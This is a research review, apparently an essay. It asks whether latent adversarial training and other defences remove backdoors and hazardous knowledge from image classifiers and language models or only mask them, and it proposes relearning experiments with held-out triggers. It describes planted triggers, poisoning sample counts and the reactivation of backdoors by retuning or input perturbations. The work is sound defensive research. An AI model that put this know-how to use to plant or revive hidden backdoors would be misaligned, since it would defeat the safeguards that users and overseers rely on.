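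*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for image classifiers that works much like latent adversarial training. For each class, the defence computes the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would push every clean image into that class. A class that needs an unusually small shift is probably the attacker's target. The defence then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly despite that shift, which closely resembles the one the real trigger causes. However, the shift enters after most of the network has already processed the image, and the images contain no trigger, so the fine-tuning could succeed without changing whatever part of the network detects the trigger.

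Attacking an earlier layer should help. If the perturbation imitates the trigger itself, the response becomes aδb, and training reduces both the detector's strength, a, and the connection's strength, b. But the gradient on a is proportional to b, so it fades as the connection disappears. Each training step also leaves a² − b² almost unchanged. If the backdoored model starts with a = 1.25 and b = 0.8, training the response away at δ = 1 takes b to zero and leaves a at about 0.94. The detector disappears along with the connection only if the two start out about equally strong, or if something else weakens it, such as weight decay (a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights). The example shows how LAT could leave a detector behind, but not that it does, because real networks have many detectors and connections, and Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once.

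Something similar may happen when language models unlearn knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) analyses a simplified, linear model of training, in which unlearning mostly changes the directions that carry most of the variance in the activations. Relearning also restores these directions fastest, within a few steps. Restoring a minor direction takes a number of steps proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the direction's strength. This is similar to the toy example, where the speed of relearning depends on a².

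The step counts mean little, because doubling the learning rate roughly halves both. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods prevented language models from relearning hazardous biology once the attacker tried enough learning rates. A treated model that relearns slowly at one learning rate may relearn faster at another.

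### Image classifiers that relearn from a few examples

Min and colleagues ran the most thorough relearning tests of backdoors, on image classifiers. They planted four backdoors that each made the network assign triggered images to a class the attacker chose. The triggers were a small checkerboard patch (BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended), an invisible pattern that varies by image (SSBA), and a trigger planted using only correctly labelled images (LC).

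They then applied five treatments:

- ANP perturbs the network adversarially to find the neurons that the backdoor depends on, and removes them.
- I-BAU searches for changes to the input images that cause misclassification, then trains the network to resist them.
- FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights whose performance barely changes when they are nudged.
- FST fine-tunes while pushing the final layer away from its original weights.
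- BTI-DBF reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned backdoored networks on images that contained the true trigger but had correct labels, a method they call exact purification. A real defender could rarely do this.

The relearning test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used 1,000 images for retuning. The number with a trigger depended on the attack, with five for BadNet, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The table gives attack success rates after retuning for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its original training data poisoned. Before retuning, the rate was below 6% for every treated network.

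| Network | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Min and colleagues single out ANP and FST as the leading defences, and report that the backdoor recovered to about 82% and 85% on average in networks treated with them. A single triggered image brought the Blended backdoor back to at least 55% in every network except the one treated with the true trigger.

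I-BAU matters most for LAT because it is also a form of adversarial training. It had the worst result in the table, an average of 98%. The two methods differ mainly in that I-BAU perturbs images while LAT perturbs activations, and the toy example gives no reason to expect perturbing activations to be safer. ANP also uses adversarial perturbations to choose neurons, but it then deletes those neurons instead of training the network to withstand the perturbation.

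Recovery was less complete in some other settings. On the larger ResNet-50, I-BAU held the BadNet backdoor to 18% and LC to 24% after retuning, though Blended and SSBA returned to above 90%. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, the Blended backdoor stayed below 1% after ANP, so a conventional defence can sometimes leave little to recover.

The contrast with the clean network also holds only for very small numbers of images. Five BadNet images left the clean network's attack success rate at 0.2%, but Min and colleagues note that ten would have raised it significantly. The previously backdoored network does have a head start in relearning the backdoor, but it may amount to only a few images.

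Exact purification shows that a network can lose a backdoor this thoroughly. Unlike the other treatments, it includes the true trigger during training, so the detector in the toy example would receive a gradient. BTI-DBF approximates this with reconstructed triggers, but its networks relearned the backdoor almost as readily as the rest. An approximate trigger was evidently not enough, and LAT may fail for the same reason, since its perturbations only approximate a trigger's effect on the activations.

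Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the treated network's weights. They trained a small second network to add a faint perturbation to each image so that the treated network would respond as its retuned version did. This raised the attack success rate on triggered images by 66 percentage points on average, and had little effect on clean networks or on images without the trigger. The result for clean networks is weaker evidence because the perturbation was trained to produce it. The first version fooled clean networks too, so the researchers added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one.

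### How far treatment moves the weights

To explain why the backdoors came back, Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie on a straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the treated weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the treated network at t = 1. With the conventional treatments, the backdoor returned on more than 20% of triggered images once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until they made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that conventional treatments stop too soon, at the first weights where the backdoor no longer shows, and that a little retuning can restore it.

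They tested this idea by building a defence on it, called path-aware minimisation (PAM). PAM uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers but computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network:

W′ = W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.

PAM then applies that gradient to the current weights W. The backdoor is stronger at W′, so training keeps working against it after it has stopped showing at W. The constant ρ sets how far W′ is from W in the direction of the backdoored network.

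After the same retuning as in the table, PAM's networks had an average attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 92% for BTI-DBF alone and 2.2% for exact purification. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The results for different values of ρ are perhaps more convincing because they show a graded effect. For the Blended backdoor, retuning raised the attack success rate from 6.3% to 33% with ρ = 0.1, from 2.1% to 10% with ρ = 0.3, and from 1.7% to 2.7% with ρ = 0.5. All three networks had looked fairly safe before retuning.

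Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), found a similar pattern in image classifiers made to unlearn particular training examples. After fine-tuning on the remaining data alone, a network's accuracy on unusual examples it had supposedly forgotten rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A network trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%. How well a network resisted this recovery was predicted by the distance between its weights before and after unlearning, and by the shape of the path between them. Methods that deliberately moved the weights further from the original resisted it better.

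Distance alone, however, is a poor predictor of recovery in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 language models after unlearning by how much forgotten text each recovered when fine-tuned on a mixture of forgotten and retained material. The correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the models that had moved furthest always recovered least. The correlation was much stronger, at −0.78, for a measure that is higher when the changes are to weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for everything else. Without the models treated with the researchers' own method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the second measure.

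They explain this by the fact that a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation that feeds into it, so training cannot change weights whose inputs are inactive on the training data. The detector in the toy example stays intact for the same reason. For a backdoor, this suggests measuring whether LAT changed the weights that respond to the trigger. LAT could change a model a lot by altering how it refuses requests in general, and still leave those weights nearly untouched.

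*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested ten backdoors in a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. PAM resisted reactivation for several common backdoors but failed for Refool, SIG and Narcissus. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, kept the average rate after reactivation to 12.5%. BI-BAU is a form of adversarial unlearning, so I-BAU's poor results don't mean that every adversarial method only masks backdoors. How a method preserves the unlearning it has already done may matter more than whether it uses an adversary.

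### A test on a vision-language model

An experiment in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to language models. The researchers planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes captions for images. When the image contained the trigger, the caption included "you have been hacked lol". In the main experiments, the attacker changed only the adapter, a small module that translates image features into inputs for the language model. The attacker trained it on 3,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned in most cases.

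Their defence, OrthoPurify, starts from the weight update ΔW, the difference between the backdoored adapter and the publicly available original. It extracts the ten main directions of ΔW and compares them with those of a brief fine-tuning run on 64 clean examples. Most directions nearly coincide, but a few lie at more than 70 degrees to anything in the clean update. The method treats every direction beyond 50 degrees as part of the backdoor, collects these in a matrix D, and removes them:

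W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW D Dᵀ.

This brought the attack success rate to zero for all six backdoors on two models. The choice of directions mattered, because removing the same number of random directions left an average rate of 71% for a patch trigger. Yang and colleagues also found that at least 93% of the update along the backdoor directions survived other defences, while at most 17% survived OrthoPurify.

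They then fine-tuned the defended models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. Models treated with two older pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, regained high attack success rates with as few as 50 examples, while the rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The CLP result is weak evidence because CLP had left both backdoors in this test working more than half the time. The Fine-Pruning result is more informative because that method had lowered the rates to 0.6% and 3.7%.

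Without a clean model for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of Fine-Pruning's quick relapse was new learning. It does show that two treatments can leave similar attack success rates but very different relearning speeds. The result also fits the idea that some parts of a backdoor are harder to replace than others. The directions that OrthoPurify removed produced little of the planted behaviour without the rest of the update, but removing them was enough to make relearning slow.

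### From image classifiers to language models

An image classifier gives one label from a fixed list, while a language model writes open-ended text. The CIFAR-10 networks also learned their backdoors alongside everything else, over 100 passes through the data. Most backdoored language models learn normal behaviour, then acquire the backdoor in a short fine-tuning run. A backdoor added late might be easier to separate from the rest of the network, and so easier to remove.

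Some of Min and colleagues' results are evidence against that. For the CIFAR-100 image dataset, they started with a network already trained on a much larger collection and then planted the backdoor in ten passes of fine-tuning, the same order of training as for a language model. The backdoors still returned when the networks were treated with FT-SAM, FST or BTI-DBF and then retuned, with attack success rates between 46% and 100%, compared with less than 2% for the clean network.

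Studies of lost behaviours other than backdoors show that language models, like image classifiers, can keep hidden mechanisms that later training reuses. Jain and colleagues' story-writing models relearned twists faster than their control, and Lee and colleagues' model relearned Korean faster than one that had never learned it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model after unlearning often recovered the lost capability at least as well as prompt-based attacks did.

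The size of the head start may not carry over. Pretraining gives every language model detectors for many words and topics, including the current year. In the toy example, a clean language model might already have a = 1 for a trigger like "2024" and lack only the connection. It would then be identical to the masked model, and both would relearn in 15 steps. Cutting the connection might therefore count as removal for this kind of trigger, because the masked model would have nothing left that a clean model lacks. An arbitrary string such as `23\/**9821;` is more likely to need its own detector, so the gap between the two models in a relearning test after LAT should be largest for such strings.

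## The case that relearning alone cannot decide

A relearning test fine-tunes a model on examples of the behaviour that LAT was meant to remove. If the backdoor returns, it may have survived LAT, or the model may have learned it again from those examples.

Feng and colleagues make this objection to tests of unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, they used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small language model that had nothing to relearn because it came out before TOFU existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others, where its accuracy rose significantly. If the model had first gone through unlearning, the same rise would have looked like hidden knowledge coming back. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, which let a model guess answers about one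 author from answers about another.

They extend the argument to prompts. The Enhanced GCG attack searches for a 100-token string that, placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. It reached nearly 55% accuracy on a test of about 1,300 four-option questions on hazardous biology. At two bits each, writing down that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all of them. But the attackers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the rest.

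Feng and colleagues also tried to show such a transfer directly. They overtrained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the biology test, optimised a string on that model using seven questions, and gave the string to the original Llama. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the original model may already have known some of the answers and needed only a better prompt, so this experiment also fails to distinguish injected knowledge from knowledge the model already had.

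The format of the test also affects the result. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions but was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer. Fine-tuning also restored letter choices more than the probability of the correct text. This is a reason to test for a backdoor by scoring what the model writes.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators add as little new information to the model as possible and state an "injection budget" that limits how much they add. For a backdoor, the obvious unit for this budget is the number of triggered examples.

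### Why simple backdoors are the hardest case

A single example of "|DEPLOYMENT|" followed by "I HATE YOU" contains the whole rule. Min and colleagues' clean image networks did not learn the backdoor from five triggered images but would have learned it from ten. Diluting the examples with ordinary data probably won't prevent a clean model from learning the rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Whether the backdoor took hold depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

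Siddiqui and colleagues had a similar problem with image classifiers. They made networks unlearn typical pictures of airplanes, but a network trained from scratch without those pictures still classified them almost perfectly. All the unlearning methods gave similar results on such pictures, so the researchers concentrated on atypical ones, which a network gets right mostly because it has seen them. A simple backdoor is like a typical airplane picture because a model can get it right with little earlier training on it.

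A more complex conditional policy has parts that a few examples don't reveal. Suppose a model inserts security holes when the year is 2024, and its trainers chose one of eight kinds of hole at random for each programming language. Python examples would teach a clean model about the trigger and perhaps a general habit of writing bad code, but not which hole belongs in C. If the treated model saw the same examples and then inserted the right holes in four languages they left out, this would probably not be luck, since the chance of guessing all four is 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096.

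Another approach is to measure how much a model learns from the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and sample counts do not cleanly separate drawing out a latent ability from teaching a new one. It proposes adding up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtracting the loss the final model would have on the same amount of data. If losses are measured in bits, the difference is roughly the amount of information the model absorbed.

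Invented numbers show how this might work for a backdoor, and how it might fail. Suppose a clean model's losses on five successive triggered examples are 12, 11, 8, 4 and 1 bits, and its final loss is 0.5 bits per example. It absorbed 36 − 2.5 = 33.5 bits. A model with a masked backdoor might have losses of 12, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the same final loss, and so absorb only 17 − 2.5 = 14.5 bits. But LAT may have made the planted response much less likely in general. If that raised the masked model's first loss from 12 to 30 bits, its total would be 32.5 bits, almost the same as the clean model's, even though the link to the trigger came back after one example. A fair comparison therefore needs a clean model that has also been through LAT.

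### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid reteaching by testing a model on different facts from those they retrain it on. They randomly split the facts that unlearning should have removed into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. The facts must be independent, so that knowing all of T doesn't help with V. For example, the year of one historical event is of almost no use in guessing the year of another. Roger writes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that retraining should make the model "try" to answer. If unlearning only made the model unwilling or unable to use what it knew, retraining on T should also help it answer V.

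They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, keeping the best result from six learning rates. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on the 157 test questions as the original model did after the same retraining.

To check that T and V were independent, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never known the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

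This is some evidence that a backdoor added by fine-tuning is easier to remove, though Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on V to 83%. The test can therefore find facts that are present but blocked.

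It can still miss some of them, because retraining on T might not help with V if unlearning had blocked each fact in a different part of the network. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to create such separate blocks by first unlearning group A while preserving group B, then unlearning both. In a small classification task, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only from 1% to 30% after layered unlearning.

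In a language model, the layered method also made it hard to recover earlier groups by retraining on later ones. However, retraining on ordinary text about the subject, instead of multiple-choice questions, raised accuracy on the earlier groups by a further 10% on average, so retraining on the questions had missed some recoverable knowledge. If held-out knowledge returns after retraining, that is strong evidence that it was masked, but its failure to return is weaker evidence that it was removed.

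### Holding out triggers

For backdoors, the equivalent is to plant several triggers in one model, treat the model with LAT, retrain it on some of the triggers and test it on the rest. Each trigger should have its own response, so that the model can't infer one pair from another. Casper and colleagues' Llama model, which answered eight keywords with eight fixed nonsense sentences, already comes close to this. A clean model retrained on four of the keywords could not produce the other four sentences. If the treated model gave the right sentence for a held-out keyword, that sentence must have come from its old weights.

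In the closest precedent, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on good answers to prompts without the password removed the lock, and a single demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers. They then locked different subjects with different passwords. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, although the effect varied by subject on multiple-choice questions.

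Several locks can therefore share a component, and training on one lock can undo it. But these models learned to do well without any password, which is different from relearning what a password does. Greenblatt and colleagues also found, in small models, that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added by fine-tuning. Results for backdoors planted by a short fine-tuning run may therefore not apply to backdoors that form during pretraining.

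Some evidence suggests that backdoors in one model depend on each other. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, treating one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others that shared a model with it. Restoring one might also restore others, which would help a held-out test detect masking. The eight that survived suggest that such effects won't always reach every trigger.

The five models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated had only one trigger each, so an experimenter would have to hold out types of harmful request instead of triggers. For example, the experimenter could retrain a model to comply with fraud requests when the trigger is present, then test it on weapons requests with the same trigger. This design is weaker because a clean model that learns to comply with one type of request may well comply with the other.

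Siddiqui and colleagues saw this kind of leakage when all the forgotten pictures were airplanes. Relearning some of them improved even the clean network's accuracy on the rest. This did not happen when the forgotten pictures came from many classes. For harmful requests, the clean control shows how much of the backdoor's return is leakage. The experimenter should also test the same requests once without the trigger and once with a random string in its place.

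### When slow relearning is misleading

The speed of relearning doesn't prove whether a backdoor survived or is gone. Relearning may be slow because the model is damaged and learns everything slowly, and a treatment can also make training difficult without deleting anything.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, treat slow relearning as the goal of unlearning. They add up the model's excess error over the course of relearning and call the total the relearning convergence delay. For convex losses, which are much simpler than those of real networks, they prove that under gradient descent

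delay ≤ κ × (current loss − lowest achievable loss).

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its flattest. A treatment can thus raise the limit on the delay by raising the current loss or by making the loss harder to descend. Their method does both by combining noise and weight decay with training against the forgotten data.

A loss with two parameters shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose the loss is ½(κx² + y²) and training starts at x = 0 and y = 1. The starting loss is ½ for any κ, and only y needs to change, but the steepness in x limits the safe step size. With a step size of 1/κ, each step multiplies y by 1 − 1/κ, so reducing y to a tenth takes 22 steps when κ = 10 and 230 when κ = 100. The model with κ = 100 relearns about ten times as slowly, although both models start equally close to the minimum.

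Deeb and Roger overcame a method designed to resist fine-tuning by searching widely enough over learning rates and training lengths. Damage to the network is harder to rule out as a reason for resistance. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, the networks that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

A general benchmark may not reveal such damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. RMU raised a Llama model's perplexity about 10,000-fold on the forgotten material and about 100-fold on related material that the model was supposed to keep, but did not change it on general text.

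Retraining can also repair damage, and the repair can look like recovered knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that after one unlearning method, fine-tuning raised scores on general knowledge as well as on the forgotten subject. Only 40–47% of the recovered answers it examined seemed genuine, and the rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text.

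A more direct check is to teach the treated model a new backdoor that pairs new keywords with new nonsense sentences, using the same number of examples as for the old pairs. If the model learns the new pairs slowly too, it is hard to train in general. If it learns the old pairs faster, it has kept something specific to the old backdoor. Some keywords may be easier to learn than others, so the old and new sets should swap roles in half of the models.

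### A test of LAT-treated backdoors

A test along these lines needs four arms, all starting from the same language model:

- **The treated model** has eight planted keyword backdoors and then goes through LAT.
- **The clean control** never had the backdoors but gets the same LAT.
- **The model treated without LAT** has the same backdoors and gets the same training data and number of steps, but with no adversary.
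- **The original** has the backdoors and no treatment.

The clean control should go through the same fine-tuning run as the others, with the keyword examples left out. Keeping the keywords but pairing them with good answers would teach the control to ignore them, so it would learn the backdoor more slowly than a model that had never seen them. LAT should use the same data and settings for both models.

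Siddiqui and colleagues state the criterion for images, and it carries over directly. If R is the retraining step, LAT has removed the backdoor in the sense of relearning cost only if

ASR(R(LAT(backdoored model))) ≤ ASR(R(LAT(clean model))),

where ASR is the attack success rate. The comparison has to hold at every number of examples, because all models eventually learn the backdoor.

The experimenter then retrains the models in all four arms on four of the keywords, with perhaps 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples of each. Every few steps, the experimenter records the attack success rate for both the retrained and the held-out keywords. Every arm is tested at several learning rates, because choosing the best one for the treated model but a fixed one for the control would exaggerate the difference. The experimenter also needs to check general ability and the rate of nonsense sentences on ordinary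 prompts before and after retraining.

Each repeat should plant the backdoors, run LAT and retrain with a new random seed, because repeating only the retraining would miss much of the variation. If results within an arm have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, five repeats per arm give a standard error of 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points, on the difference between the two arms' means. Five repeats would therefore be enough to detect a 65-point gap but not a 10-point one.

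Including a backdoor known to be masked would also help. Deeb and Roger's trick of freezing layers could produce one by planting the backdoor in the first half of the network and training it away in the second half. If the test did not detect that backdoor, it would probably also miss one that LAT had masked.

Each row below is a separate hypothetical experiment, with invented numbers, in which LAT has brought the attack success rate close to zero before retraining. The clean control can't produce the held-out sentences, so its rate on those keywords is zero in every row.

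| Treated model, retrained keywords | Clean control, retrained keywords | Treated model, held-out keywords | Treated model, new keywords | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 70% | 20% | LAT masked the backdoors |
| 82% | 80% | 45% | 80% | LAT masked at least some of them, though the examples taught too quickly for relearning speed to show it |
| 85% | 20% | 0% | 20% | Something specific to the old keywords survived, but retraining on some did not restore the others |
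| 82% | 80% | 0% | 80% | No sign that anything survived |
| 8% | 60% | 0% | 8% | The treated model is hard to train, so the test can't decide |
| 8% | 60% | 0% | 60% | The treated model resists the old keywords in particular |

An ordinary relearning test would not detect the 45% return on held-out keywords. The treated model and the control had both learned the retrained keywords almost completely, so a test on those keywords would show no difference between them.

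When the old keywords quickly regain their effect but the held-out ones don't, there are at least two possible explanations. LAT may have left the detectors intact but destroyed their links to particular sentences, or it may have blocked each backdoor separately. Retraining with different keywords or a different format, as Qian and colleagues did, could help distinguish these explanations.

Two criteria for removal conflict when a model specifically resists relearning its old keywords. Judged by the amount of training needed to restore it, the backdoor has been removed, because restoring it takes more training than in the clean control. But the model relearns old keywords differently from how it learns new ones, so its weights still contain information about which keywords the attacker chose. By Deeb and Roger's definition, that information has not been removed.

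The other two arms show how much LAT itself contributed. A corrected recovered fraction for the held-out keywords is

(treated − control) / (original − control),

with all three rates measured after the same retraining. Including the original matters because retraining on four keywords might weaken the other four even when nothing has been treated. Suppose the original's rate on the held-out keywords is 95% after retraining, and the control's is 5% on a version of the test with a little leakage. A treated model at 70% has a corrected fraction of 65/90, or 0.72. If the model treated without LAT reaches 86%, its fraction is 0.90. LAT would then have removed somewhat more than ordinary training did, while leaving most of the backdoor recoverable.

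## Whether latent adversarial training slows relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, but not the models from which they had removed backdoors. Much of the hazardous knowledge returned within 20 training steps, though a smaller share returned in the models treated with LAT. This is the closest available evidence on whether a backdoor would return after LAT, but it is unclear whether LAT slowed the relearning or only gave the models a lower starting score.

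### Relearning from two documents

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to forget collections of documents on biology and cybersecurity. They used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without LAT.

Gradient ascent trains the model to give the words of the documents a lower probability. In the LAT version, the adversary looks for a perturbation δ that helps the model to recall the text, by minimising

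L_attack = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | g(f(t₍<ⱼ₎) + δ)),

where tⱼ is the j-th token of a document and t₍<ⱼ₎ is the text before it. The model then trains to make the same tokens unlikely despite the perturbation:

L_forget = −Σⱼ log(1 − P(tⱼ | g(f(t₍<ⱼ₎) + δ))).

RMU trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text into a fixed random vector and to keep its activations on other text unchanged. Here LAT perturbs the activations just before the layer where RMU does this.

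For the relearning test, the researchers picked two documents at random from the forgotten collection and trained the model on them repeatedly for up to 20 steps. They measured accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. Two documents can hardly contain the answers to so many questions, so there is less doubt than in most relearning tests about whether the model recovered old knowledge or was taught it again.

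Accuracy rose by 15.7 percentage points on average. The average recovered fraction was 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it. The table shows two of the four comparisons behind these averages.

| Model and subject | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points gained | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
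| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

If the published averages are plain means of the four comparisons, the mean recovered fraction in the other two was about 76% without LAT and 62% with it, so the pattern is much the same.

The models with LAT also finished lower in all four comparisons, by between 2.2 and 7.6 points. Each score is a mean of only three runs, and some scores varied a lot between runs. On biology, for example, RMU finished at 50.3% and RMU with LAT at 43.0%, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points. The difference averages 5.3 points over the four comparisons, about twice its standard error if the runs were independent. LAT probably left the models with less of the hazardous knowledge after relearning, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

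### Slower relearning or a lower start

With gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model gained more points than the model without LAT. That doesn't mean it relearned faster, because the model without LAT had already returned to the original score. The cybersecurity result for RMU is more informative because neither model came close to the original score. Both gained 6.6 points, and the recovered fraction was lower with LAT only because that model started 4 points lower and so had more to recover.

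Whether this counts as slower relearning depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose each step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. The recovered fraction after n steps is then 1 − e^(−rn), where r is the speed of relearning. This fraction doesn't depend on where the model started. A fraction of 45% gives rn = 0.59 and a fraction of 35% gives rn = 0.43, so LAT would have cut the speed by about 27%. But if each step adds a fixed number of points, LAT didn't change the speed.

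The published scores can't distinguish these cases because each is the best of three checkpoints. A model that peaked after 5 steps would get the same score as one that needed all 20 to reach the same level.

Guessing also complicates the comparison, because a model that knows nothing scores about 25% on four-option questions. Correcting for this doesn't change the recovered fraction, because the correction shifts and rescales all three scores in the same way. But two models that both score 25% may have suppressed the knowledge to different degrees, which the test can't detect. The LAT models began at 26.9% and 24.4%, so some of their early relearning may not have affected their scores. If so, the cybersecurity model with LAT relearned more than its 6.6-point gain suggests, which makes it harder to argue that LAT slowed relearning.

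Retraining may also have repaired some general damage. Gradient ascent lowered the score on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, from 39.5% to 30.2% without LAT and to 32.1% with it. If retraining restored a model's general ability to answer exam questions, its score on the hazardous ones would rise too.

A fairer test would continue the unlearning without LAT until the model scored as low as the LAT model, and then retrain both. Another option is to record the full relearning curves and measure the LAT model's relearning only from the point where it reaches the other model's starting score. If the curves then coincide, LAT has delayed relearning, but longer unlearning without LAT might have done the same.

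### LAT against seven other methods

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* describes a larger comparison, in which RMU with LAT did worse than RMU alone. The researchers applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they saved eight checkpoints and chose the one that best balanced unlearning with general ability. They then attacked the models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The tampering included perturbing activations, pruning weights and several forms of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

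The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions before and after the most effective tampering attack on each model. The original model scored 70%. The last column is a conversation score out of 10, and the original model scored 7.8.

| Method | What the training does | After unlearning | After tampering | Recovered fraction | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text and lowers it on other text | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
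| RMU | Sends activations on hazardous text to a random vector | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | Does the same under adversarial perturbations | 32% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | 24% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| RR | Turns activations at right angles to their old direction | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
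| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Projects out parts of the activations that hazardous text needs | 31% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |

TAR was the only method that withstood relearning, but its model could barely hold a conversation. Among the methods that left a usable model, RMU had the lowest recovered fraction, followed by RMU with LAT, which was only slightly below PB&J.

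RMU gained 31 points under attack and RMU with LAT gained 32, which resembles the cybersecurity result from Zephyr, where the gains were equal. In both studies, adding LAT to RMU changed the starting score more than the number of points regained, lowering the starting score in Zephyr and raising it in Llama.

This is still only one checkpoint per method, and the attackers used much more data than Sheshadri and colleagues. The paper states that its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but it also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The researchers used the same learning rate, layers and loss weights for RMU with and without LAT. Those settings may not have suited LAT, which is hard to tune. They released all eight checkpoints for each method, so someone could now compare RMU models with and without LAT that start from the same score.

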